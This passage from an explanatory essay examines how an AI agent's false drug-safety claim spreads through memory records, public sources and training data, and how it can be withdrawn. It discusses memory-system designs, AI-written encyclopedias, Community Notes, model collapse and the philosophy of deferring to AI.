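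| "A + B: safe together" | The case report and the empty search | It falls |
| "A with B needs no heart monitoring" | The safety claim | It falls |
| "Give B in the evening" | The safety claim or, separately, the manufacturer's leaflet | It stands on the leaflet |
| Heart ward's summary of 12 drug pairs | The safety claim and 11 other entries | The agent rebuilds it from the 11 |
| Routine that skips the interaction check | The safety claim | The pharmacist switches it off |
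| 3 draft orders | The safety claim | The pharmacist cancels them |
| 4 orders that patients have not yet taken | The safety claim | Staff collect the drugs |
| 7 orders that patients have taken | The safety claim | Nobody can undo them |

The pharmacist should switch off the routine and cancel the drafts first, because they can still cause harm while she works through the rest. The hospital can't undo the doses that seven patients have already taken, but it can tell those patients, monitor their hearts and let a doctor decide whether they should stop taking the drugs. Without the graph, nobody would know which seven patients to call.

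Withdrawing a claim should leave a record, or the agent may derive the claim again. In He and Yu's typed provenance graph, a new item never overwrites the one it replaces, and if a source is no longer available, anything derived from it points to a marker recording that fact. The pharmacy could keep "A + B: safe together" under the heading "withdrawn in June, because one unmonitored patient cannot establish safety". The heading should include the reason because an agent that knew only that the sentence was wrong could repeat the inference and write "B well tolerated with A" the following week.

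Restoring a backup from before the claim was stored would be quicker and need no links. But it would also discard every correct entry that staff and the agent had added since, perhaps including a warning about another pair of drugs, and it would not recall the orders already sent to the wards.

### Memory systems that can take a belief back

Some recent designs do for language-model agents roughly what Doyle's program did for earlier software. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom later built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, separate writing a record from committing it as a belief, much as a database separates a draft change from a final one. Their software commits a record only if its writer is confident enough or its source has high authority. The record must also be in date, survive a comparison with rival entries, and not depend on any record awaiting withdrawal.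 Certain tools, such as those that send money or email, stay blocked while relevant records are still drafts.

Every record lists what it derives from. When somebody revokes one, the software follows the links and handles each dependent item by type. It revokes dependent beliefs, and it sets aside summaries, profiles and shared copies until an agent can rebuild them from what survives. If an action used a reversible tool, the software logs a duty to compensate. Otherwise, it logs the action as a leaked effect. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent wrongly believes that order 841 qualifies for a refund. Revoking that belief sets aside the customer profile built on it and flags the refund if the agent has already paid it.

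MemTX is stricter than truth maintenance because it revokes every belief derived from the withdrawn one, even if that belief has a second, independent source. In the pharmacy, it would also revoke "Give B in the evening", and somebody would have to commit that claim again based on the leaflet. A hospital might accept the extra work, because wrongly keeping a drug claim is usually worse than entering a correct one twice.

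Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods on 90 cases, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were ordinary tasks that a method should not block. Another 56 cases combined several faults. The table shows the percentage of cases each method handled entirely correctly, including the required withdrawals.

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best other | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best other |
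|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

The comparison favours MemTX because the researchers wrote the cases around the six kinds of failure it is meant to prevent, and each group of harder cases depends on one of its parts. A test of a rival system, Cordon, is more telling. When Li and colleagues added cascading withdrawal to Cordon and changed nothing else, its score on the 90 cases rose by 10 to 17 percentage points on all five models. Removing the same feature from MemTX lowered its score by about 11 points.

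In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, MemTX was the only method with which no model took an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, it completed all 24. The improved Cordon, which had scored slightly higher on the main cases, completed half and caused harm in a quarter.

Getting the cascade right is difficult even for its designers. Li and colleagues had a program check about 5.5 million possible states of the system. During this work, they found that cancelling a draft sometimes failed to withdraw what depended on it. They fixed the fault, and the final check found no violations. In the two harder cases with the longest chains of dependence, the software withdrew every affected record when it ran without a model, but it didn't produce a corrected belief within the limits of the test. A pharmacy in that position would know that its old claim was wrong but wouldn't have a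 corrected one.

#### Links that nobody recorded

MemTX can repair only what its records link together. In one group of harder cases, an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on the summary. Every model failed all of these cases under all nine methods. GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring where it came from, so MemTX had no link to follow.

Linking each new entry to everything the agent had read beforehand would catch most hidden copies, but withdrawing one entry would then remove far too many others. If the agent reads 20 entries before writing one, and the hospital withdraws 2% of its entries in a year, about a third of the new entries (1 − 0.98²⁰) would lose at least one supposed source and be withdrawn too, most of them for no good reason.

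MemTX permanently labels each tool as reversible or irreversible, so a label can also be wrong when it matters. For example, a refund may be reversible only until the bank settles it, and a drug order can be cancelled only until the patient swallows the tablet. When MemTX logs a duty to compensate, somebody still has to carry it out.

#### Degrees of belief

Other designs store more than one possible conclusion. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that calls an online service several times and gets no reply. An ordinary memory system records only that the service failed, which loses the possibility that the fault was temporary. The proposed system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a probability for each, so later evidence can change the probabilities. It had the best average performance on the two benchmarks its designers used.

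*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes storing each change of belief as a separate record, with a cap that depends on the information's source. These records should make it easier to calculate the effect of withdrawing a claim. If the odds that A and B are safe start out even, and two independent reports each multiply them by 4, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Withdrawing one report lowers them to 4 to 1, or 80%. A system that had stored only "94%" could not calculate the reduction.

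In the same paper, one set of answers on a memory benchmark scored 59.97 points with a lenient language-model judge and 32.45 with a strict count of matching words. A small lead for one memory system over another may therefore reflect the scoring method.

### What removal leaves behind

How thoroughly the pharmacy can remove a claim depends on where the claim is stored.

| Where the claim is | How to remove it | What may survive |
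|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Delete or edit the line | Copies in summaries and in sessions already under way |
| Retrieval database | Delete the passage and its place in the search index | Reworded passages and backups |
| Knowledge graph | Delete the link | Further links that software derived from it |
| Stored skills | Rewrite the procedure and test it again | An assumption that nobody wrote down as a sentence |
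| Weights | Edit the weights, or train the model again | The same claim in answer to a different question |

Weights are the hardest to correct, because they contain no separate entry for the claim and no links to what follows from it. *Knowledge editing* changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. An edited model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether A and B are safe together, yet still suggest B when she asks what to give a patient who takes A. A larger edit may correct more of these answers, but it is more likely to disrupt other abilities that rely on the same weights.

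*Unlearning* aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain material. A model that no longer repeats the material may still contain it, and a differently worded prompt or further training could bring it back. Retraining from scratch without the material is the surest method, but it is very expensive for a large model and works only if the developer can find every document that made the claim.

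Testers can only sample the model's answers. If they ask an edited model 100 randomly chosen questions about A and B and never see the old claim, they can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 3% of such answers. If staff on a ward ask 1,000 of these questions a year, they could still get up to 30 wrong answers. A hospital will usually do better to keep drug claims in the record, where staff can find them, and not edit the model's weights.

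### How researchers test withdrawal

Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the agent life cycle, which fits their count of 27 works out of 435. They say deletion in current systems changes what the agent retrieves, and that this is different from real erasure. They also list rollback as a new opening for attackers. Someone who could trigger a withdrawal could remove a true warning and everything built on it. The pharmacy should therefore control who may withdraw an entry as carefully as who may add one.

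The survey lists five properties that persistent state should keep as it moves through the life cycle. Two apply directly to withdrawal. *Deletion propagation* means that a deletion also reaches whatever derives from the deleted item, and *rollback traceability* means that people can trace what a rollback has to undo. The other three concern provenance and limits on authority and scope. An agent that resets after each task satisfies all five automatically, because it has nothing left to delete or trace.

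Memory tests usually score answers, so a system can do well even if a deleted claim remains in three summaries. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, whose pilot version, AOEP-v0, scores how a system changes and repairs its state. Each test consists of a stream of events and snapshots of the system's state, which a program checks against fixed obligations. For the pharmacy, the events might be the arrival of the safety claim, an order based on it and the claim's withdrawal. The program would then check whether the claim is still in the summary and whether the order has been flagged.

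The pilot looked at the software that currently manages agents' memory and illustrates which necessary fields it doesn't expose. This is a more basic question than whether agents repair their mistakes. If a memory product has no field for what an entry derives from, neither a tester nor the hospital can check whether a deletion reached everything it should have.

### How many false entries remain

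A simple model shows why the spread of an error matters as much as its removal. The figures are an illustration and do not come from any hospital. Let 20 new false entries arrive in the record each month. Each false entry already there gives rise to r more per month, through summaries and further inferences, and staff or software remove a share c of the stock S. Then

next month's stock = S + 20 + rS − cS

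If c is larger than r, the stock settles at 20 / (c − r), the level at which net removals, (c − r)S, equal the 20 arrivals.

| Removed each month (c) | New entries per false entry each month (r) | Stock of false entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 400 |
| 10% | 9% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 10% | Grows by 20 a month without limit |
| 15% | 5% | 200 |

With c at 10% and r at 5%, the hospital could halve its stock of false entries by admitting 10 a month instead of 20, or by raising c to 15%. If cascading withdrawal also removed one false descendant with each false entry, c would in effect be 20%, and the stock would settle at about 133.

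The number of false entries also takes years to level off. A record that starts with none has about 184 after one year and 283 after two, and eventually approaches 400. An audit at the end of the first year would find fewer than half as many false entries as the same rates eventually produce.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others, so an average removal rate can be misleading. Suppose half of the new false entries are obvious and staff remove 19% of them a month, while the other half are subtle and staff remove only 1%. If each kind produces more of the same kind at 5% a month, the number of obvious entries levels off at about 71 while the number of subtle ones grows without limit, even though the two removal rates average 10%. A claim that overlooks a danger to one patient in 5,000 is likely to be subtle, because nearly every patient who takes the drugs will be fine.

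## How AI claims enter the public record and return as evidence

Errors in the pharmacy's record can also spread outside the hospital. Suppose that in May, before the patient fell ill, the hospital published its list of drug pairs on its website. A health blog copied the line "A + B: safe together". In July another hospital's agent found the blog and added the claim to its own public list. By then the first hospital had withdrawn its entry but had told nobody outside. When its agent next searches the web for A and B, it finds the blog and the other hospital's list, which look like two separate sources but both come from the agent's own sentence.

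In circular citation, the sources that seem to confirm a claim derive from the claim itself. The problem is older than AI. Wikipedia's editors have long had to watch for newspaper articles that took an unsourced sentence from Wikipedia and later served as its source. Language models produce far more text that can start such a loop.

A published claim can return in two ways. A system may retrieve the page containing it while answering a question, which can happen within days and often leaves a link. A developer may also train a later model on the page, which takes much longer and usually leaves no link.

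### AI-written pages as sources for other AI systems

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia on October 27, 2025. Lawfare (2026) reports that it opened with roughly 885,000 machine-generated articles and has since grown to over 6 million. ChatGPT, another company's chatbot, soon began to cite it. When The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then the latest ChatGPT model, more than a dozen questions, it cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Some of the questions were about the salaries of an Iranian paramilitary force and the biography of the historian Richard Evans.

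beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports a larger count by the marketing-software company Ahrefs. Across 13.6 million prompts, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers (about 2%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21%). Many of the Grokipedia citations seem to have been in answers to obscure or very specific questions. The low overall share is less reassuring for such questions, because obscure topics have few other pages that could contradict a mistake.

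These counts show that one company's model cites pages that another company's model wrote. They don't show how many of the cited passages were wrong, or whether any claim returned to the system that produced it. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would have to open the cited Grokipedia article and check its references to learn what it relied on. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cites sites that Wikipedia does not, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site InfoWars.

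A reference to a study that doesn't exist can enter the public record and later be cited as evidence. In May 2025 the news outlet NOTUS reported that a White House commission's report on children's health cited seven studies that did not appear to exist. The White House blamed formatting and issued a corrected version. Language models often invent references, though that alone doesn't prove that one wrote these. Once an official document lists a nonexistent study, another author may copy the reference without looking for the study. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for works found only in other works' reference lists, so an invented study can appear in search results with citations.

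The amount of public text that comes from AI is hard to measure. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate by Russell and others that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language articles on the web were mainly AI-written, although few of them ranked well in search. Both estimates depend on software that classifies text as AI-written based on its wording, and neither measures accuracy. A reporter may have checked every fact in an article that a model drafted, and a person may have typed out a chatbot's false answer by hand. The share that matters for the pharmacy is the share among the pages its agent retrieves about A and B, which could be far from either figure.

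Readers often see no source at all. *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* (Ozturkcan, 2026) uses "zero-click AI" for systems that present a finished answer without prominent sources, so readers don't need to visit another page. Ozturkcan argues that hyperlinks let readers trace a claim to whoever made it, and that these designs remove that ability. The paper offers no measurements and attributes the harm to design choices that companies could reverse, for instance by showing sources by default. A visible link would help with circular citation only if the reader or agent followed it far enough back to see that two pages had the same origin.

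### Three ways of deciding what the public sees

Wikipedia, Grokipedia and X's Community Notes each decide which claims to show millions of readers, and they give AI very different roles in that decision.

| Project | Who writes | Who decides | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | People, with narrow exceptions for AI | Volunteer editors, who can reverse one another's changes | Support in published sources, and agreement among editors |
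| Grokipedia | The model Grok; users may suggest changes | Grok | The model's own review |
| Community Notes | People and AI programs | Human raters, through a scoring algorithm | "Helpful" ratings from people who usually disagree |

#### Wikipedia restricts who may write

On November 24, 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors could still add model-written text to existing articles. Volunteers accepted a broader version on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content", on the grounds that such text often violates several of the site's core content policies.

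There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and accept some after reviewing them, provided that the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. By March 27, the wording had narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The German-language Wikipedia had already adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

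In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Adair (2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the English discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, worried that an agent can work around the clock and cause more disruption than any human editor, even one using a language model. The worry is about labour as much as accuracy, because a volunteer may need an hour to check an article that a model wrote in a minute.

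Enforcement is difficult. Under the guideline, style alone cannot justify sanctions because some people write like language models, so editors should check whether the text meets the content policies. Since September 2026 the site has also warned users who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata, and a filter has logged edits with possible AI-sourced citations. Retyping a model's paragraph avoids the paste warning.

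Wikipedia's guideline also allows circular citation, because it restricts who may write an article but not how the cited sources were written. If a newspaper publishes a model's false claim, an editor can summarise the newspaper in her own words and comply fully with the guideline. Editors then have to catch the mistake by applying Wikipedia's older requirement for reliable sources, which depends on their knowing which newspapers check what their models write.

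#### Grokipedia lets a model review the changes

Wikipedia editors can change articles directly and undo each other's changes, but Grokipedia users can only propose edits. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) describes how a language model acts as the central reviewer, deciding whether to accept each proposal and generating an explanation. Grokipedia shows each proposal's progress in a public log, so outsiders can at least see what the model decided.

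CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, which found that Grok was now both suggesting and approving most changes. Its proposals had overtaken those from people around January. The median decision took roughly three minutes in the first months, according to PPC Land. If the same model writes a claim and then reviews it, gaps in its knowledge can affect both steps, so its approval adds less assurance than an outside reviewer's would.

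This arrangement then failed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of Grok's judgement. PPC Land, drawing on Lawfare's findings, describes a mass rewrite around March 14 that broke the links between user suggestions and the passages they referred to. Accepted edits were then relabelled as rejected in the log, although in several cases the article contained the change. On April 24 the site stopped processing edits, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck. More than three months later it had still not processed any of them, and the company had given no public explanation, according to ThePrint's *Musk's Grokipedia isn't updating anymore. No edits since April, say researchers* (2026). During those months, readers who spotted an error had no working way to get it corrected, while chatbots could still cite the page.

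#### Community Notes lets AI write and people rate

Community Notes adds short, sourced corrections to posts on the social network X. Contributors propose notes and rate other people's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note becomes public only if contributors who have usually disagreed in past ratings find it helpful. Programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but they cannot rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) defends this division of work by arguing that people should trust a note because of who approved it, regardless of who wrote it.

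The scoring rule works by separating a note's general appeal from its appeal to one camp. In outline, the algorithm predicts each rating as

rating ≈ μ + u + n + (v × s)

Here μ is the average rating, u is how generous this rater tends to be, n is the note's general helpfulness, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. It then publishes notes whose n exceeds a threshold.

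In a simple example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ and u are zero, and raters have v = −1 in one camp and v = +1 in the other. Ninety raters from the −1 camp find a note helpful and ten from the +1 camp do not. The values n = 0.5 and s = −0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If 80% of each camp finds a second note helpful, that note gets n = 0.8 and s = 0. The second note scores higher, although 90% of all raters found the first one helpful. The real algorithm also pulls n towards zero when a note has few ratings, and a note needs about ten ratings to become public.

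Agreement between opposed camps is better evidence than agreement within one, because the camps are less likely to share the same bias, but it doesn't show that a note is true. A note that repeats a false belief about a drug can pass if both camps hold that belief, and a true note will probably fail if one camp rejects it. The raters also read the same note with the same links, so their judgements are far from independent.

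##### How much of the writing AI now does

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June a single program, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of notes and wrote 52% of those that became public. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which built the program, but the company has released its code and the program uses the same public interface as other AI writers.

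A new AI writer must submit 50 notes that pass automatic checks. For example, at least 95% must have links that load, though a page that loads may not support the note. After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they rejected, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

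The Community Writer tries to predict raters' approval at every stage. It chooses posts likely to receive a successful note, drafts notes using models that include one trained on notes people had found helpful, and discards drafts that other models predict will fail. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every 60 seconds and may delete the note after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, and the program used just 22% of all ratings. The writer also learns what raters like, which will match the truth only as far as raters can recognise it.

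Human raters can therefore block a note from becoming public, but AI programs increasingly propose the notes that raters vote on. On 42% of the posts with a public note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues interpret this as people being content with the AI's version, but some contributors may never have seen the post, or may have stopped competing with a faster writer. On another 30%, no AI had proposed a note, so people still cover many posts that the programs miss.

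##### Results on accuracy and speed

Most of the evidence concerns helpfulness. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and among those at either extreme. It was largest on subjects with established authorities, such as health, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

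But only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and the difference in how many became public was no longer statistically significant.

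On strict accuracy, Miller and colleagues cite Allen and others (2024), who judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That study came before the AI writers, so it supports the rating rule on one medical subject but isn't evidence that the AI writers are accurate. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI notes that were plainly wrong, including one written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021. Raters kept the examples about Trump from becoming public.

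Notes were slow to appear from the start. They took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022, according to a digital-democracy institute's study reported by Fortune (2025). AI has since increased the supply. The daily number of public notes by all writers rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and when the Community Writer and another writer both wrote on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. These figures don't show how long the average post now waits for a correction, because a proposed note still needs to be rated.

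### Correcting a claim after publication

The delay matters because a correction can only affect what happens after it appears. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a post has a note. If the note appears after a post has had 20% of the reposts it would get without one, it prevents 46% of the remaining 80%, or about 37% of the total. If it appears after 80% of those reposts, it prevents about 9% of the total.

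A correct decision to reject a note can also have little effect, because screenshots of the draft don't update when raters reject it. According to CJR, an AI writer proposed a note in October 2025 falsely claiming that a recent video of large protest crowds in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on one of them and later deleted the post. The program eventually published a screenshot of the mistake as a correction.

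Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so readers can see who changed a claim and when. That history covers only Wikipedia's own pages. A chatbot may still give the old version from its weights, and a blog that copied it will stay wrong until its owner corrects it. The pharmacy's graph of dependent entries likewise covers only entries in its own software. If the hospital simply removes the line about A and B from its website, the second hospital's agent will find nothing there to contradict the blog. A notice at the same address, with the date of the withdrawal and the reason, would at least let later searches find that the claim was withdrawn.

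### Training models on earlier models' output

A correction is even harder to pass on if it arrives after training. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training on AI text could also damage the models themselves. They trained each model on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared early, and later models produced increasingly poor text, which they called model collapse.

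Rare material can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose 1,000 texts discuss A and B, and two of them mention a dangerous heart rhythm. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new texts mentions the danger is (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, no later model can recover the warning from its training data. If each new model repeats this process, the chance that the warning has disappeared rises to about 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten.

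The calculation assumes that each generation throws away all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) objects that developers usually add new data to what they already have. When the researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output, the error in their mathematical model no longer grew without limit, and the models in their experiments did not collapse. In the example, the two original warnings would always remain, but they could become hard to notice because after ten rounds they might be only two among 11,000 texts.

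Later work has made both positions more precise. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that, in a simplified prediction task, even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result assumes that the generated data contain systematic errors, which more data of the same kind cannot average out. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) reported that discarding bad outputs can prevent the decline, provided that the selection process can tell good outputs from bad ones.

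Language models have kept improving as AI text has spread across the web, so developers are not causing collapse by replacing all their original data with it. Keeping the original data preserves variety but does not protect against a common mistake. If 998 of the 1,000 original texts contain the mistaken claim that A and B are safe, a model that learns them accurately will usually reproduce it.

### When people and models adopt one another's views

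People are part of this loop too. They read a model's answers, which influence what they write, and their writing supplies text for the next model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that this exchange can entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the diversity of views. They support this with a formal model, simulations and records of ChatGPT conversations, in which the diversity of what users wrote fell after new versions were released. The fall fits the hypothesis, but a change in who used ChatGPT, or what they used it for, could also have caused it.

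Whether a mistake grows depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. As an illustration, let some error push a model's confidence in a false claim up by one unit. Users move by a fraction *a* of any change in the model, and the next model moves by *b* times the users' change. The total effect on the model is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab), if ab is less than 1

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the error levels off at about 1.4 units. With both at 0.95, it reaches about 10. If *ab* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Many people repeat the same answer, so *b* can exceed 1 if training mistakenly counts each repetition as independent evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, lock-in similarly occurs only with enough trust in both directions.

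The calculation leaves out evidence from outside the loop. A hospital that records dangerous heart rhythms in patients who take drugs A and B can correct both people and models. Lock-in is a greater risk where such feedback is weak or slow, as with claims about distant history or a side effect that occurs in one patient in 5,000.

Another worry is knowledge collapse, in which people stop gathering knowledge that the models don't supply. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) modelled people choosing between a cheap AI source that favours common views and a costlier search across the full range of views. In his main scenario, making the AI source 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. The result depends on the AI omitting rare views and on people underestimating their value. If people notice what they are missing, more of them pay for the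 wider search and the harm shrinks.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) raise a similar worry without assuming that AI gives bad advice. In their model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. Good personal advice from AI saves them that effort, so shared knowledge stops growing and can eventually disappear. This result assumes that people cut their effort sharply when advice improves, and that AI does not replace the general knowledge they would have produced. An AI system that ran useful experiments and published them would weaken the second assumption.

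Some evidence suggests that people are moving away from shared sources. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, noticed an 8% fall in visitors in 2025 and attributed it to generative AI and social media. That fall doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are contributing or that knowledge is being lost. For A and B, a more direct measure would be whether doctors still investigate and publish cases like the one in June when an agent can already tell them which drug to give instead.

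## When people should defer to an AI system's claims

A doctor who stops investigating because an agent has supplied the answer is deferring to the agent, and sometimes she is right to. Suppose that in tests the pharmacy's agent correctly classified drug pairs as safe or unsafe 95% of the time, while a nurse working alone was right 70% of the time. A patient is due to receive drugs C and D. The nurse has already concluded that the pair is unsafe, but the agent's answer is "safe". Most philosophers who write about authority would say the nurse should give the agent's answer a lot of weight. They disagree about what she should do with the reasons she already had.

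### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that an authority's verdict should replace those reasons. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates this thesis, called preemption. Under preemption, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them. The nurse can remember why C and D worried her, but she stops using the worry to decide.

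Zagzebski adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory concerns authorities that tell people what to do. She also adapted his account of when an authority is legitimate. In her version, the nurse may treat a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the source than by working the answer out herself.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Assume that safe and unsafe pairs are equally common, that the nurse and the agent are each as accurate on one kind as on the other, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then 1,000 questions would come out like this:

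| | Nurse right | Nurse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 665 | 285 |
| Agent wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the agent is right on 285 of those, odds of about 8 to 1. A nurse who always follows the agent gets 950 answers right. If she sides with herself in one disagreement out of five, and picks those occasions no better than chance, she gets 900. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) reports Raz's conclusion that she can match the authority's performance only by letting its judgement preempt hers altogether.

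Doctors can lose accuracy by making too little use of an AI system's advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a more accurate system. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers wrote its prompts and the relevant facts in a written case are already picked out.

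### Keeping your reasons in the total

On the total evidence view, a person treats the authority's verdict as one reason, usually a strong one, and weighs it together with everything else she knows. If the nurse has to choose between the two answers about C and D, she should also follow the agent on this view, because the odds still favour its answer by 8 to 1. But she should be 89% sure that the pair is safe, because she counts her own judgement as well, rather than the 95% she would take from the agent's record if she preempted.

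The 95% is an average over the cases where the nurse and the agent agree, in which their answer is right about 98% of the time, and the cases where they disagree, in which the agent is right 89% of the time. The difference matters when the nurse can do something other than obey. If the hospital wants her to ring the pharmacist whenever there is more than a one-in-ten chance that a pair is unsafe, she should ring about C and D, but a nurse who preempts would not.

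The cases of agreement illustrate an argument by Katherine Dormandy, which Jäger sets out in terms of probability. If a person has a good reason of her own for a claim that an authority also believes, her reason and the authority's belief together normally support the claim better than the authority's belief does alone. Under preemption, she would discard the support that raises the probability from 95% to 98%.

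Defenders of preemption reply that a layperson who adds her own reason to the authority's belief would be counting the same evidence twice, because the authority has probably considered that reason already. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemption on this basis. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains a reason to think that the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she has, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly.

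Whether an authority has evaluated a person's own reasoning depends on the case. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route and an altitude with some care. His instructor called the plan nonsense and prescribed a different route at a much lower altitude, without giving a reason. Bocheński followed the order, but he couldn't tell from the exchange whether the instructor had thought about his calculations. Similarly, a nurse who reads "C + D: safe" on a screen can't tell from those words whether the AI system has taken the nurse's own reasoning into account.

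Preemption has a second drawback if the nurse wants to understand the answer and not just have it. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it gives problematic results. He proposes a Socratic model, in which a good authority helps people see which of their reasons were sound and how much weight each one deserves. A teacher who wanted pupils to replace all their reasons with "the teacher thinks so" would be a bad teacher. This objection matters less on a night shift, when the nurse needs the right answer, than during her training.

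In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Jennifer Lackey rejects any general policy, arguing that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. She also raises the problem of people whose community has taught them to trust the wrong sources. Someone brought up among extremists may conscientiously judge that an extremist preacher is more likely than she is to reach the truth. If she then replaces her own reasons with the preacher's, as preemption requires, she sets aside doubts that might have helped her get out. Jäger points out that the preacher is not an authority under definitions that require real superiority. This answers the objection to the definition but is little help to her, because she cannot tell whether the preacher really is superior.

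### Shared errors and private evidence

The figure of 8 to 1 depends on the nurse and the agent making mistakes independently. They may not, for example if she trained on the same reference books that the agent searches. At one extreme, she also makes all 50 of the agent's mistakes, and the agent is right whenever they disagree. When they agree, they are right 700 times out of 750, or about 93%, so she should be slightly less confident in a shared answer than the agent's overall record would suggest. At the other extreme, they never make the same mistake, and the agent is right in six disagreements for every one in which the nurse is right. With two possible answers and these accuracies, the nurse has no reason to prefer her own answer, however much their mistakes overlap.

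Errors that several advisers share can change which claim people should believe, though, just as copied web pages could. If three AI systems that are each right 80% of the time agree with each other and disagree with a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, they outweigh her as long as all four err independently. If the three run on the same model and always give the same answer, they count as one adviser, and the pharmacist is more likely to be right.

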